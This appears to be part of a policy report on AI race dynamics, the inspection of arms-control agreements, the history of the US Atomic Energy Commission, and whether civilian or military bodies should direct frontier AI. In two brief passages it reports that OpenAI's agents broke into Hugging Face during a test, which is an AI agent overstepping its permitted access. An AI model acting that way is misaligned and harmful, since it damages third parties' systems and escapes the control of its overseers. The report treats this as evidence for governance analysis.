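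Take two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both are then in the same position, and they will settle on a safety level that neither wants to change:

1. If both choose s, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of s/2.
2. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, it also wins when its rival is ahead in capability by less than d. That adds about d to its chance of winning.
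3. The team now expects (s − d)(1/2 + d), which is roughly s/2 + d(s − 1/2).
4. Cutting safety therefore pays whenever s is above 1/2, and raising it pays whenever s is below 1/2. Both teams settle at 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2.

For example, if both teams choose 0.8, each has an expected payoff of 0.4. A team that drops to 0.7 wins 59.5% of the time and raises its expected payoff to about 0.417, so it has a reason to drop. If both choose 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, and a team that moves to 0.4 or 0.6 gets slightly less.

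Now suppose that everyone knows both capabilities, and that they are 0.7 and 0.5. The weaker team gains nothing from its rival's success, so it would give up all its precautions for a chance to win, leaving it with a score of 0.5. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2, the size of its lead. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three parts that are equal on average, so the lead and the leader's safety level both average 1/3, and the risk is 2/3.

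Both results match the paper's general formulas, in which n is the number of teams and µ is the highest possible capability. With no information, each team's safety is µ/(en), or 1/2 here. When µ is no larger than e, the risk with public information is 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), or 2/3 here.

### What the comparison leaves out

The rise in risk from 1/2 to 2/3 comes entirely from teams learning their own capability, so it does not show that rivals should keep their capabilities secret from each other. Armstrong and colleagues also analyse a case in which each team knows only its own capability. In the two-team example, a team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is again 2/3.

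Armstrong and colleagues defend the case of total ignorance by arguing that researchers did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work. That was reasonable in 2013. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the last two columns below are the better guide to what openness between rivals would change. The percentages follow from the paper's formulas:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
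|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capability 0 to 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, capability 0 to 2, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability 0 to 1, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, capability 0 to 1, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When capabilities vary more widely, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, so the risk falls in every column. But openness between rivals now raises the risk from 33% to 42%. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are close in capability.

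Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, and openness then lowers it further. The weaker team now gets something from its rival's success, so it has a reason not to push the rival into carelessness. A team with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. With half enmity and capabilities from 0 to 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

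### When luck matters

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Real research also depends on luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. There, a state whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)). The number m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much the result depends on the scores rather than on luck. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

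Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead goes further toward settling the outcome, because a state then gains more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Two states that learn they are far apart compete less and take more care, but if they learn they are close, each may drop its precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless small leads nearly settle the race. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher.

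Secrecy may do little to reduce the risk even in a very decisive race. If the state with the higher score always won, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues would put the risk in the same example at about 49% whether or not the rivals knew each other's capabilities.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are searching for a workable idea and high when they are improving a known technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would require and were spending heavily to build one. On this reasoning, competing to train a larger version of an existing AI model is a fairly decisive contest, more so than competing to find a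 new training method. Governments act on what they believe about m, so unfounded talk of a quick and certain victory could make a race more dangerous.

The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame secrecy for part of the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Since most of the American build-up came after this discovery, it is hard to believe that earlier honesty would have prevented it.

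They also use the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to show that openness can start a race. The Soviet success was public and the United States was close behind, so it hurried and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Sputnik is good evidence that a public demonstration can speed up a competitor, but weaker evidence about whether the competitor becomes careless.

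In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests can cause one too, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the rivals know, because each state controls less of the total risk and has less reason to take precautions. This version is closer to how AI is developed, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race.

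### The rival who is not quite far enough behind

A state may also be able to wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which two states gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version it understands better.

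The most dangerous competitor in this race is a capable laggard with a bitter rival. It can still win, but only by using technology it does not fully understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the risk falls. A laggard usually holds back if it has no real chance of winning or could accept losing, and in those cases catching up raises the risk.

Openness can do more than calm a state that is far behind. A laggard can learn where it stands from a published test score, but published code or methods also help it advance. They could turn a hopeless laggard into a dangerous one, or bring a dangerous one level with the leader.

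Stafford and colleagues also find that sharing safety research can raise the risk. In their example with low enmity (0.3), one state leads, and each use of the most powerful AI version available has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is above about 20%, both states can settle on avoiding that version. If safety research brings it below about 17%, both use it at every stage. In the model, lowering the chance per use from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%, because the states now take a risk they had been avoiding.

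The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the dangerous version. If they are, making it safer only reduces the risk. This makes the case for safety exchanges between the United States and China stronger than one might expect, but only if both are already willing to use dangerous systems. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger.

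The models together give these rough conditions for revealing what a state's AI can do:

| Situation | Likely effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| The rivals are far apart, and the one behind cannot win by cutting corners | Falls |
| The rivals are close, and a small lead decides the race | Rises |
| Luck matters a great deal | Usually falls |
| Enmity is low, and cutting corners matters more than skill | Falls |
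| The disclosure also gives a hopeless laggard the means to compete | Rises |

It is hard to say which row fits the United States and China. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap is public, and anyone can test the systems that both countries release, so only their unreleased systems could be much of a surprise. In these models, the answer depends on whether China could overtake the United States by cutting safety. If the American lead comes mainly from having more chips, China probably could not. The row about close rivals fits the leading American companies better, since they are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors.

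### Why arms control is rare

Most of these race models leave out agreements, which create another reason to fear openness. Two states that limited their weapons could often keep the same balance of power for less money, yet states seldom agree to such limits. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Inspections can remove that fear, so Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states so often refuse them.

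One argument is that inspectors see more than they came to check. On this view, an agreement can last only if inspections are likely enough to detect cheating but don't reveal so much about a rival's weaknesses that the inspecting side would rather attack or rearm than keep the agreement.

In a simplified version, suppose a state gains 3 by cheating unnoticed and loses 2 if caught. Cheating no longer has an expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 60%, because 40% of 3 equals 60% of 2. If inspections good enough to reach 60% would also show the other side how to win a war, no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, and the two states will fail to agree even if neither wants to cheat.

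Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own survival. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A government that refuses AI inspections might likewise be protecting something other than a forbidden model.

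The trade-off also helps explain which weapons states limit. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to observe. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how low its military supplies had fallen.

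Negotiators can sometimes redesign an inspection to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time. It then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed less access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

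Coe and Vaynman argue that states would always reach a deal if inspections had no effect on their security. Their argument assumes that states meet repeatedly and can punish cheating. In the earlier worked example, the states chose only once, so perfect inspections did not end the prisoner's dilemma.

But Coe and Vaynman concede that their model leaves out limits that harm the civilian economy, an omission that matters far more for AI than for battleships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the problem that states want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. In a 2026 book, Vaynman also argues that domestic political uncertainty, after a change of leader or during social unrest, can lead rivals to accept agreements, some with very intrusive inspections.

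### Data centres and model weights

Satellites can find a large data centre, but permitted and forbidden work inside it look much alike. An inspector might learn the building's weak points and also see customers' private data or work done for an intelligence agency. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, inspections are easier to accept at a commercial site in an open society, where outsiders already know a lot and few military secrets are nearby. A government could move its secret work to separate buildings, but its rival would then want to inspect those too.

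Model weights are harder to inspect safely than missiles, because an inspector with access to the weights could copy them, and a copy works as well as the original. No government would give a rival its best weights just to prove it was keeping an agreement.

Inspectors could query the model without copying it. They would then learn how capable it is, which can make a close race more dangerous, and they might find ways around its safeguards. Comparing hashes of the weights avoids both problems, but a match proves only that the model is the declared one, not what it can do.

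Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and keep out spies, which is difficult after what happened in Iraq. Better satellites and other remote sensors would reduce the need for inspectors. Such sensors helped with missiles in fixed silos, but small data centres are harder to spot.

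### Can rivals reveal one thing and hide another?

Openness can mean several things. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly beneficial in both the short and the long run, but finds the longer-term effects of openness in general harder to judge. Together with the race models and the work on arms control, this supports treating four kinds of information differently:

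| What a state reveals | Likely effect | What it may give away as well |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Depends on the gap, the enmity and the role of luck | The methods behind them |
| Safety methods | Good if they remove most of the danger; a partial fix may encourage use | Ways to make models more capable |
| Intentions | Good if the rival believes them | Military or commercial plans |
| Compliance | Makes agreements possible | Weak points of the inspected site |

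In the two-team race, evidence of compliance has a different effect from evidence of capability. Suppose an inspector could hold both teams to complete safety. If neither team knew who was ahead, each would have a 1/2 chance of winning, with no risk of disaster. Each team's expected payoff would be 1/2, compared with 1/4 in the race, so both would sign an agreement to be inspected.

If both knew who was ahead, a laggard with full enmity would expect a payoff of zero with or without the agreement, so it would have no reason to sign. With half enmity and a lead of 0.2, the laggard's payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and it would sign. Bitter rivals may therefore do better if they agree on inspections before comparing their AI systems' capabilities. The race models also do not undermine the case for openness in a trust dilemma, because there each side needs to know whether the other is holding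 back, not how capable its AI systems are.

Inspectors can check compliance without learning much about a model's capabilities if the rule limits something else. For example, they can confirm that a training run stayed below a compute limit without learning how the developer trained the model or how it performs. If an agreement instead bans models that can design a biological weapon, inspectors have to test for that ability, so the proof of compliance also reveals what the model can do.

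Safety information is even harder to separate from capability information in public warnings. When Anthropic explained why it was withholding Claude Mythos, it gave software companies a reason to fix their weaknesses. It also told every competitor that a model could find such weaknesses on a large scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that just showing something is possible can increase competition. Rivals would learn less from a private warning to the affected companies, but the public would also know less about the danger.

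In all these race models, lower enmity either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, so a believable promise not to use AI for domination would be valuable. But intentions are hard to prove. Khrushchev's boast shows that a government can lie about its weapons when a lie seems useful, and it can lie about its aims just as easily. A rival will therefore look for evidence in what the government does, which again means checking compliance.

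Safety methods can also be useful in bargaining, apart from what they reveal. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that a leader could share technical discoveries in exchange for a laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. The laggard would lose this benefit if it broke the promise. The leader would have to choose discoveries that would not help the laggard build that technology.

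A compute limit remains the easiest rule to check without revealing much else, but it has to fall as algorithms improve. To know when to lower it, the two governments would have to test what the permitted models can do and agree on the results.

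## What did civilian control of atomic energy change?

When the Second World War ended in August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. It had to decide who would control atomic energy at home and whether an international body should control it everywhere. Congress created a civilian agency to control it at home in 1946, but the international plan stalled at the United Nations. People who want civilian control of AI can cite that agency as a precedent, but it turned out very differently than many of its early supporters had hoped.

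### The May–Johnson bill

The army had run the Manhattan Project and helped write the first bill for peacetime control of atomic energy. Two War Department lawyers modelled the new agency on the wartime one. Their draft gave military officers four of the nine seats on its governing commission and limited the president's power to dismiss commissioners. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a revised version in October 1945. Under their bill, the commissioners would work part-time, and the agency would be run by an administrator and a deputy, both of whom could be serving officers.

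General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant defended the bill in the House. They argued that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, disagreed. They expected a full-time military administrator to dominate the part-time commissioners, and they wanted to discuss their research freely again now that the war was over. Under the bill, anyone who broke its security rules could face ten years in prison and a fine, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists as $100,000.

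The scientists disagreed about the bill. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but the opponents lobbied hard in Washington, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up. President Harry Truman, who had wanted Congress to pass it quickly, eventually abandoned it too.

### How Congress changed the McMahon bill

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival to the May–Johnson bill in December 1945 and presented the choice as civilian or military control. He exaggerated, because the May–Johnson bill also provided for a commission with civilian members. The bills differed more in how much power military officers could hold and how freely scientists could share their work.

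| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commissioners and a powerful administrator | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners, confirmed by the Senate |
| Role of officers | Could hold the top two posts | No exemption to let serving officers be commissioners | An officer runs the weapons division, and a military committee can appeal to the president |
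| Information | Strict security rules | Strong emphasis on open research | Secret unless the commission releases it |

The changes to the information rules followed a spy scandal. In February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, who had worked at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed a Soviet spy ring. In a closed session, Groves told McMahon's committee that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had leaked some of the wartime project's secrets to Moscow. Congress then rewrote the section "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information".

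The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called restricted data, which covered the design and use of atomic weapons, the production of their nuclear material and the use of that material for power. Everything in this category was secret until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm, whereas normally a document is secret only if an official decides it is. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because the rule could cover even an idea that a scientist had worked out alone.

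The law that created the civilian agency was harsher on secrecy than the bill the scientists had defeated, which threatened them with ten years in prison. Under the new law, someone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death if the jury recommended it.

Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee, with representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses, including the manufacture and storage of bombs. If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the secretaries of war and the navy. Either secretary could then appeal to the president, who made the final decision.

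The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote and the House by 265 to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

### Who owned the plants and held the bombs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the army on 1 January 1947. It took ownership of the existing bombs, all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can power a bomb) and every plant able to make enough of it for a weapon. But companies and universities still did much of the work under contract. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

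Owning the bombs, holding them and deciding when to use them were separate powers. The Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act did not say who could order their use.

On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed forces asked for custody of all the bombs. Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle the weapons before they had to use them. The military could also spread the bombs among more sites and help improve their design. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, replied that only his staff had the expertise to look after the bombs safely, and that civilian control was a matter of principle.

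Truman rejected the request two days later. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), drawing on Lilienthal's diary, quotes Truman as telling the officials "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. The diary is one side's account, but the National Security Archive has a separate record of the meeting that agrees on Forrestal's main reasons and Lilienthal's objection. In September Truman tacitly approved a policy paper that reserved for the president the decision to use atomic weapons.

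Civilian custody lasted only a few more years. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so the AEC could send the rest of a bomb abroad and keep the core. It began sending bombs without cores to bases in Britain in August 1950, two months after the Korean War started. In April 1951 Truman gave the military some complete weapons. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, calls this "a break in civilian custody". Starting in 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower went much further in transferring weapons to the military.

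A short AEC history of these transfers accompanies *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which Belk, a White House aide, wrote in 1961. According to this history, Eisenhower told the AEC in 1955 to keep custody of some of the dispersed weapons, apparently the more powerful ones. A year later the AEC agreed that military officers could act as its "custodians", so civilian custody of these weapons existed mainly on paper. By 1960 Eisenhower's orders left less than 10% of the stockpile with the AEC. Belk thought that the AEC wanted to keep custody and had written the history to make that case, but the president's orders and their dates do not depend on the AEC's opinion.

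### An arms race under a civilian owner

The stockpile grew throughout this period. These totals come from figures that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified and, for 1967, from the Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010):

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The AEC |
| 1950 | 299 | The AEC, with some non-nuclear parts at military bases |
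| 1953 | 1,169 | Mostly the AEC, but Eisenhower began transferring nuclear cores |
| 1957 | 5,543 | Shared, with officers acting as AEC custodians |
| 1967 | 31,255 | The armed forces held nearly all of them |

The number of weapons rose ninetyfold between 1947 and 1953, when the AEC still held most of them. The law required the president to set fissionable material production every year and to expressly approve making bombs, so elected civilians approved the expansion. Truman disliked the bomb, but he also feared the Soviet Union, which tested its own in August 1949. Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, complained at the 1948 meeting that 98% of atomic energy spending already went to weapons.

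The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five of each could belong to the same party. Few congressional committees have known as much about an agency or had as much power over it. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and, unlike other permanent joint committees, send bills to both chambers.

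The committee mostly used that power to demand more weapons, under either party. McMahon, who had campaigned for civilian control, became its chairman and one of the strongest supporters of a larger arsenal. The committee also met largely in secret, so other members of Congress often had to rely on what it told them. Its good access to information let it check what the AEC was doing, but did not lead its members to favor fewer weapons.

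The hydrogen bomb debate is the best evidence that civilian institutions at least gave opponents of the arms race a hearing. In October 1949 the AEC's General Advisory Committee, nine civilians chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build it, and most of the five commissioners agreed. Under a military agency, this advice might never have reached the president. But Truman had also heard from the Joint Committee and the armed forces, who wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 he ordered work on it to go ahead.

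Civilian ownership did not stop the arms race. It may have slowed the race, but nobody knows how many weapons a military agency would have built. Civilian custody kept bombs out of military hands during the Berlin crisis. But the rule that only the president could authorise their use remained after civilian custody ended, so that safeguard did not depend on who held the bombs.

### Secrecy and the break with Britain

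British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt had agreed in 1943 and 1944 to continue cooperating. But the 1946 Act barred the AEC from giving restricted data even to close allies. The Senate had not seen the 1943 agreement, and McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had seen the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Congress changed the law.

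The secrecy did less to hold back the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Act came too late to prevent that leak, though it may have prevented others.

American voters also learned little about the nuclear arsenal their government was building. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) records that the government released its stockpile totals for the years up to 1961 only in 1993, and those for later years in 2010.

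The history of atomic energy shows that a civilian agency can be as closed as a military one if the law requires it. It also weakens the claim that AI must be under military authority to be secure. It doesn't prove that civilian ownership causes secrecy, since the army had been just as secretive during the war, and Congress tightened the secrecy rules in the atomic energy bill because of spying.

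### One agency to promote and regulate

A 1954 law allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. It required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. These duties could conflict, because strict rules could make reactors more expensive and discourage the companies the AEC was trying to attract. The AEC had the main federal responsibility for the safety of civilian nuclear energy until 1975 (Walker, 1997).

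The AEC had similar conflicts of interest in its weapons work. It was the only legal buyer of American uranium until 1966, but private companies dug the ore, so the government denied that it had to regulate the miners' safety. Many miners got lung cancer from radon gas. A 1995 report concluded that the government had failed to require proper ventilation or adequately warn the miners. In 1949 the AEC deliberately released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plant in a secret experiment, and nearby residents did not find out until 1986. An independent regulator might have objected to both practices, if it had been allowed to know about them.

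By the early 1970s even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) two jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to do this, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), presented the change as a way to manage the work more efficiently. Congress abolished the AEC and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Research and weapons production went to another civilian agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy, a civilian department that still builds America's nuclear weapons. In 1977 Congress also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which, like the AEC, had promoted the industry it oversaw.

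### The plan for international control

While Congress was debating the McMahon bill, the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how international control might operate. Lilienthal led its expert advisers, and Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied only on inspections. A plant that produces fuel for power stations can also produce material for bombs, so inspectors at a nationally owned plant would have to judge whether its owners planned to make bombs.

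The report proposed to end national control of the dangerous work. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and own the plants and reactors that could produce bomb material. Countries could still use small research reactors and radioactive materials for medicine. This arrangement would simplify inspection, because any nationally owned enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

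The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government might seize the plants on its own territory, but everyone would see it, and other countries could use their own plants to respond before it could build many bombs.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

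Each side proposed that the other take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Moscow also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the Authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their weapons, nine by the official count for 1946, with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States also cast doubt on the sincerity of its offer by testing two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946.

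At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. Better terms might not have saved it. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered.

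The 1946 Act prohibited sharing even industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Because countries did not reach an agreement, the restriction stayed in place, though Congress had written it as if it might be temporary.

### What carries over to AI

Congress could put atomic energy under civilian ownership fairly easily because the government already owned nearly all of it. Private companies own most frontier AI, so any national AI project would have to begin by buying these companies, seizing them or persuading them to join. The commercial stakes are also much higher for AI. Nuclear power had no customers in 1946, and the first full-scale American plant did not open until 1957, whereas millions of people and businesses already use AI. A law that made all knowledge of AI secret would therefore stop much ordinary work.

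With AI, secrecy would also have to protect the finished product. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but Soviet engineers still needed a reactor and several years to make the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would already have the finished model, so guarding weights is more like guarding bombs than blueprints. The theft could be harder to notice than a bomb's, though, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

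The lessons about institutions apply more directly. A law could make a civilian agency the owner of frontier models without settling who holds the weights or who can order their use in war, and a president could later give both powers to the Pentagon. The AEC's conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it could also return. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, has both "innovation" and "standards" in its name and belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. The conflict is milder than the AEC's because the centre has no power to regulate, but it would grow if Congress gave the centre authority over releases. Congress also has no legal right to continuous information about the Super Intelligence Force like the one the Joint Committee had for the AEC.

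The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would be harder to copy, because it relied on control of uranium and thorium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and an international authority could own the largest data centres as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned reactors. But the same chips run ordinary services, which governments would have to let people keep using. AI researchers have also cut the compute they need for the same results by two-thirds every year, which bomb designers never managed with plutonium. As a result, an authority that controlled only the largest data centres would have to keep taking over smaller ones.

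## What would be gained and lost if the military ran frontier AI?

The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, yet it built thousands of bombs in secret. Civilian control therefore guarantees little, and the case for or against military control has to rest on what soldiers would do differently. There are three main options for AI: private firms could keep building frontier models under stronger regulation, a civilian agency could direct the work, or the Pentagon could direct it. The agency or the Pentagon would probably hire the same firms as contractors.

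This debate often conflates two questions: whether to merge frontier development into one national project, and whether soldiers or civilians should direct it. Many of the gains people expect from military control, and some of the dangers, would come from the merger.

### The case for "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state direction in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". In the chapter *IV. The Project*, which is mainly a prediction, he writes that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He expects the leading firms to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become government employees, and the Pentagon might deal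 with the project as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

His first reason is the risk of theft. He thinks no private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights if it made that its top priority. In his view, only the government could vet and monitor staff closely enough and defend the data centres. He considers this reason almost sufficient by itself, because a firm's precautions do little good once a less careful state has a copy of its model.

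Aschenbrenner also asks who should command such a powerful weapon. He fears that the chief executive of a private firm could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He calls his answer Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who trusted institutions that had lasted. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. He writes that AI firms' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

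He argues that a single project could delay a training run by three months for safety, which competing firms cannot easily do. He thinks regulation would be too slow once the situation changes every week. He is "not confident" that a government project would be competent, but he is confident that the alternative is worse. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

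*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* contrasts Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector with his plan, which it calls the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. He says working at an AI firm changed his mind, and his contractor model stops short of outright nationalisation. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the more fundamental objection that describing AI as a matter of national security is dangerous. It also says he gives too little thought to a pause and is too pessimistic about international collaboration.

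### How his forecasts have held up

No merged project exists as of early December 2026, though his deadline has not passed. He expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and the Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord fit that part of the forecast. But the Force coordinates existing agencies, the accord is voluntary, and the firms still compete.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting key AGI breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and calls all the leading American laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

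The public evidence is more limited. American agencies accuse Chinese firms of distillation, which does not require a spy. Prosecutors have charged one OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. Nobody has publicly shown that China stole a frontier model's weights, but this does not show that the weights are safe, because a successful thief would keep the theft secret.

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff let a test continue after a security alert. This supports Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the firms, but it does not show that soldiers under orders to beat China would have stopped the test.

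### Three arrangements compared

No country has run a frontier AI project under military authority, so most of the judgements below borrow from other technologies.

| Criterion | Private firms under regulation | Civilian agency | Military project | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Weak by default, but the state can set standards and help | Strong if intelligence agencies help | Strong, but a bigger target | Evidence from past leaks; analogy for AI |
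| Safety and testing | Competition hurries testing but also exposes rivals' faults | No sales pressure, but the agency may protect its own programme | Can be excellent or careless | Evidence on firms; analogy for the state |
| Speed | Quick decisions, divided compute | Pooled compute, slower hiring and buying | Pooled compute and priority for supplies, slowed by secrecy | Rough calculation and analogy |
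| Outside scrutiny | Courts, press, state laws and competitors | Congress, inspectors and public records | Congress and inspectors, mostly in secret | Evidence |
| Talent | High pay, open to foreigners | Lower pay, some clearances | Clearances exclude many people | Evidence |
| Lawful command | The chief executive decides, within the law | Officials decide under a statute | A clear chain of command up to the president | Law today; theory for advanced AI |
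| Civilian benefits | Immediate | Depends on the agency's mandate | Probably late | Analogy |
| A rival's reading | Ambiguous | Somewhat less threatening | Preparation for war | Analogy |

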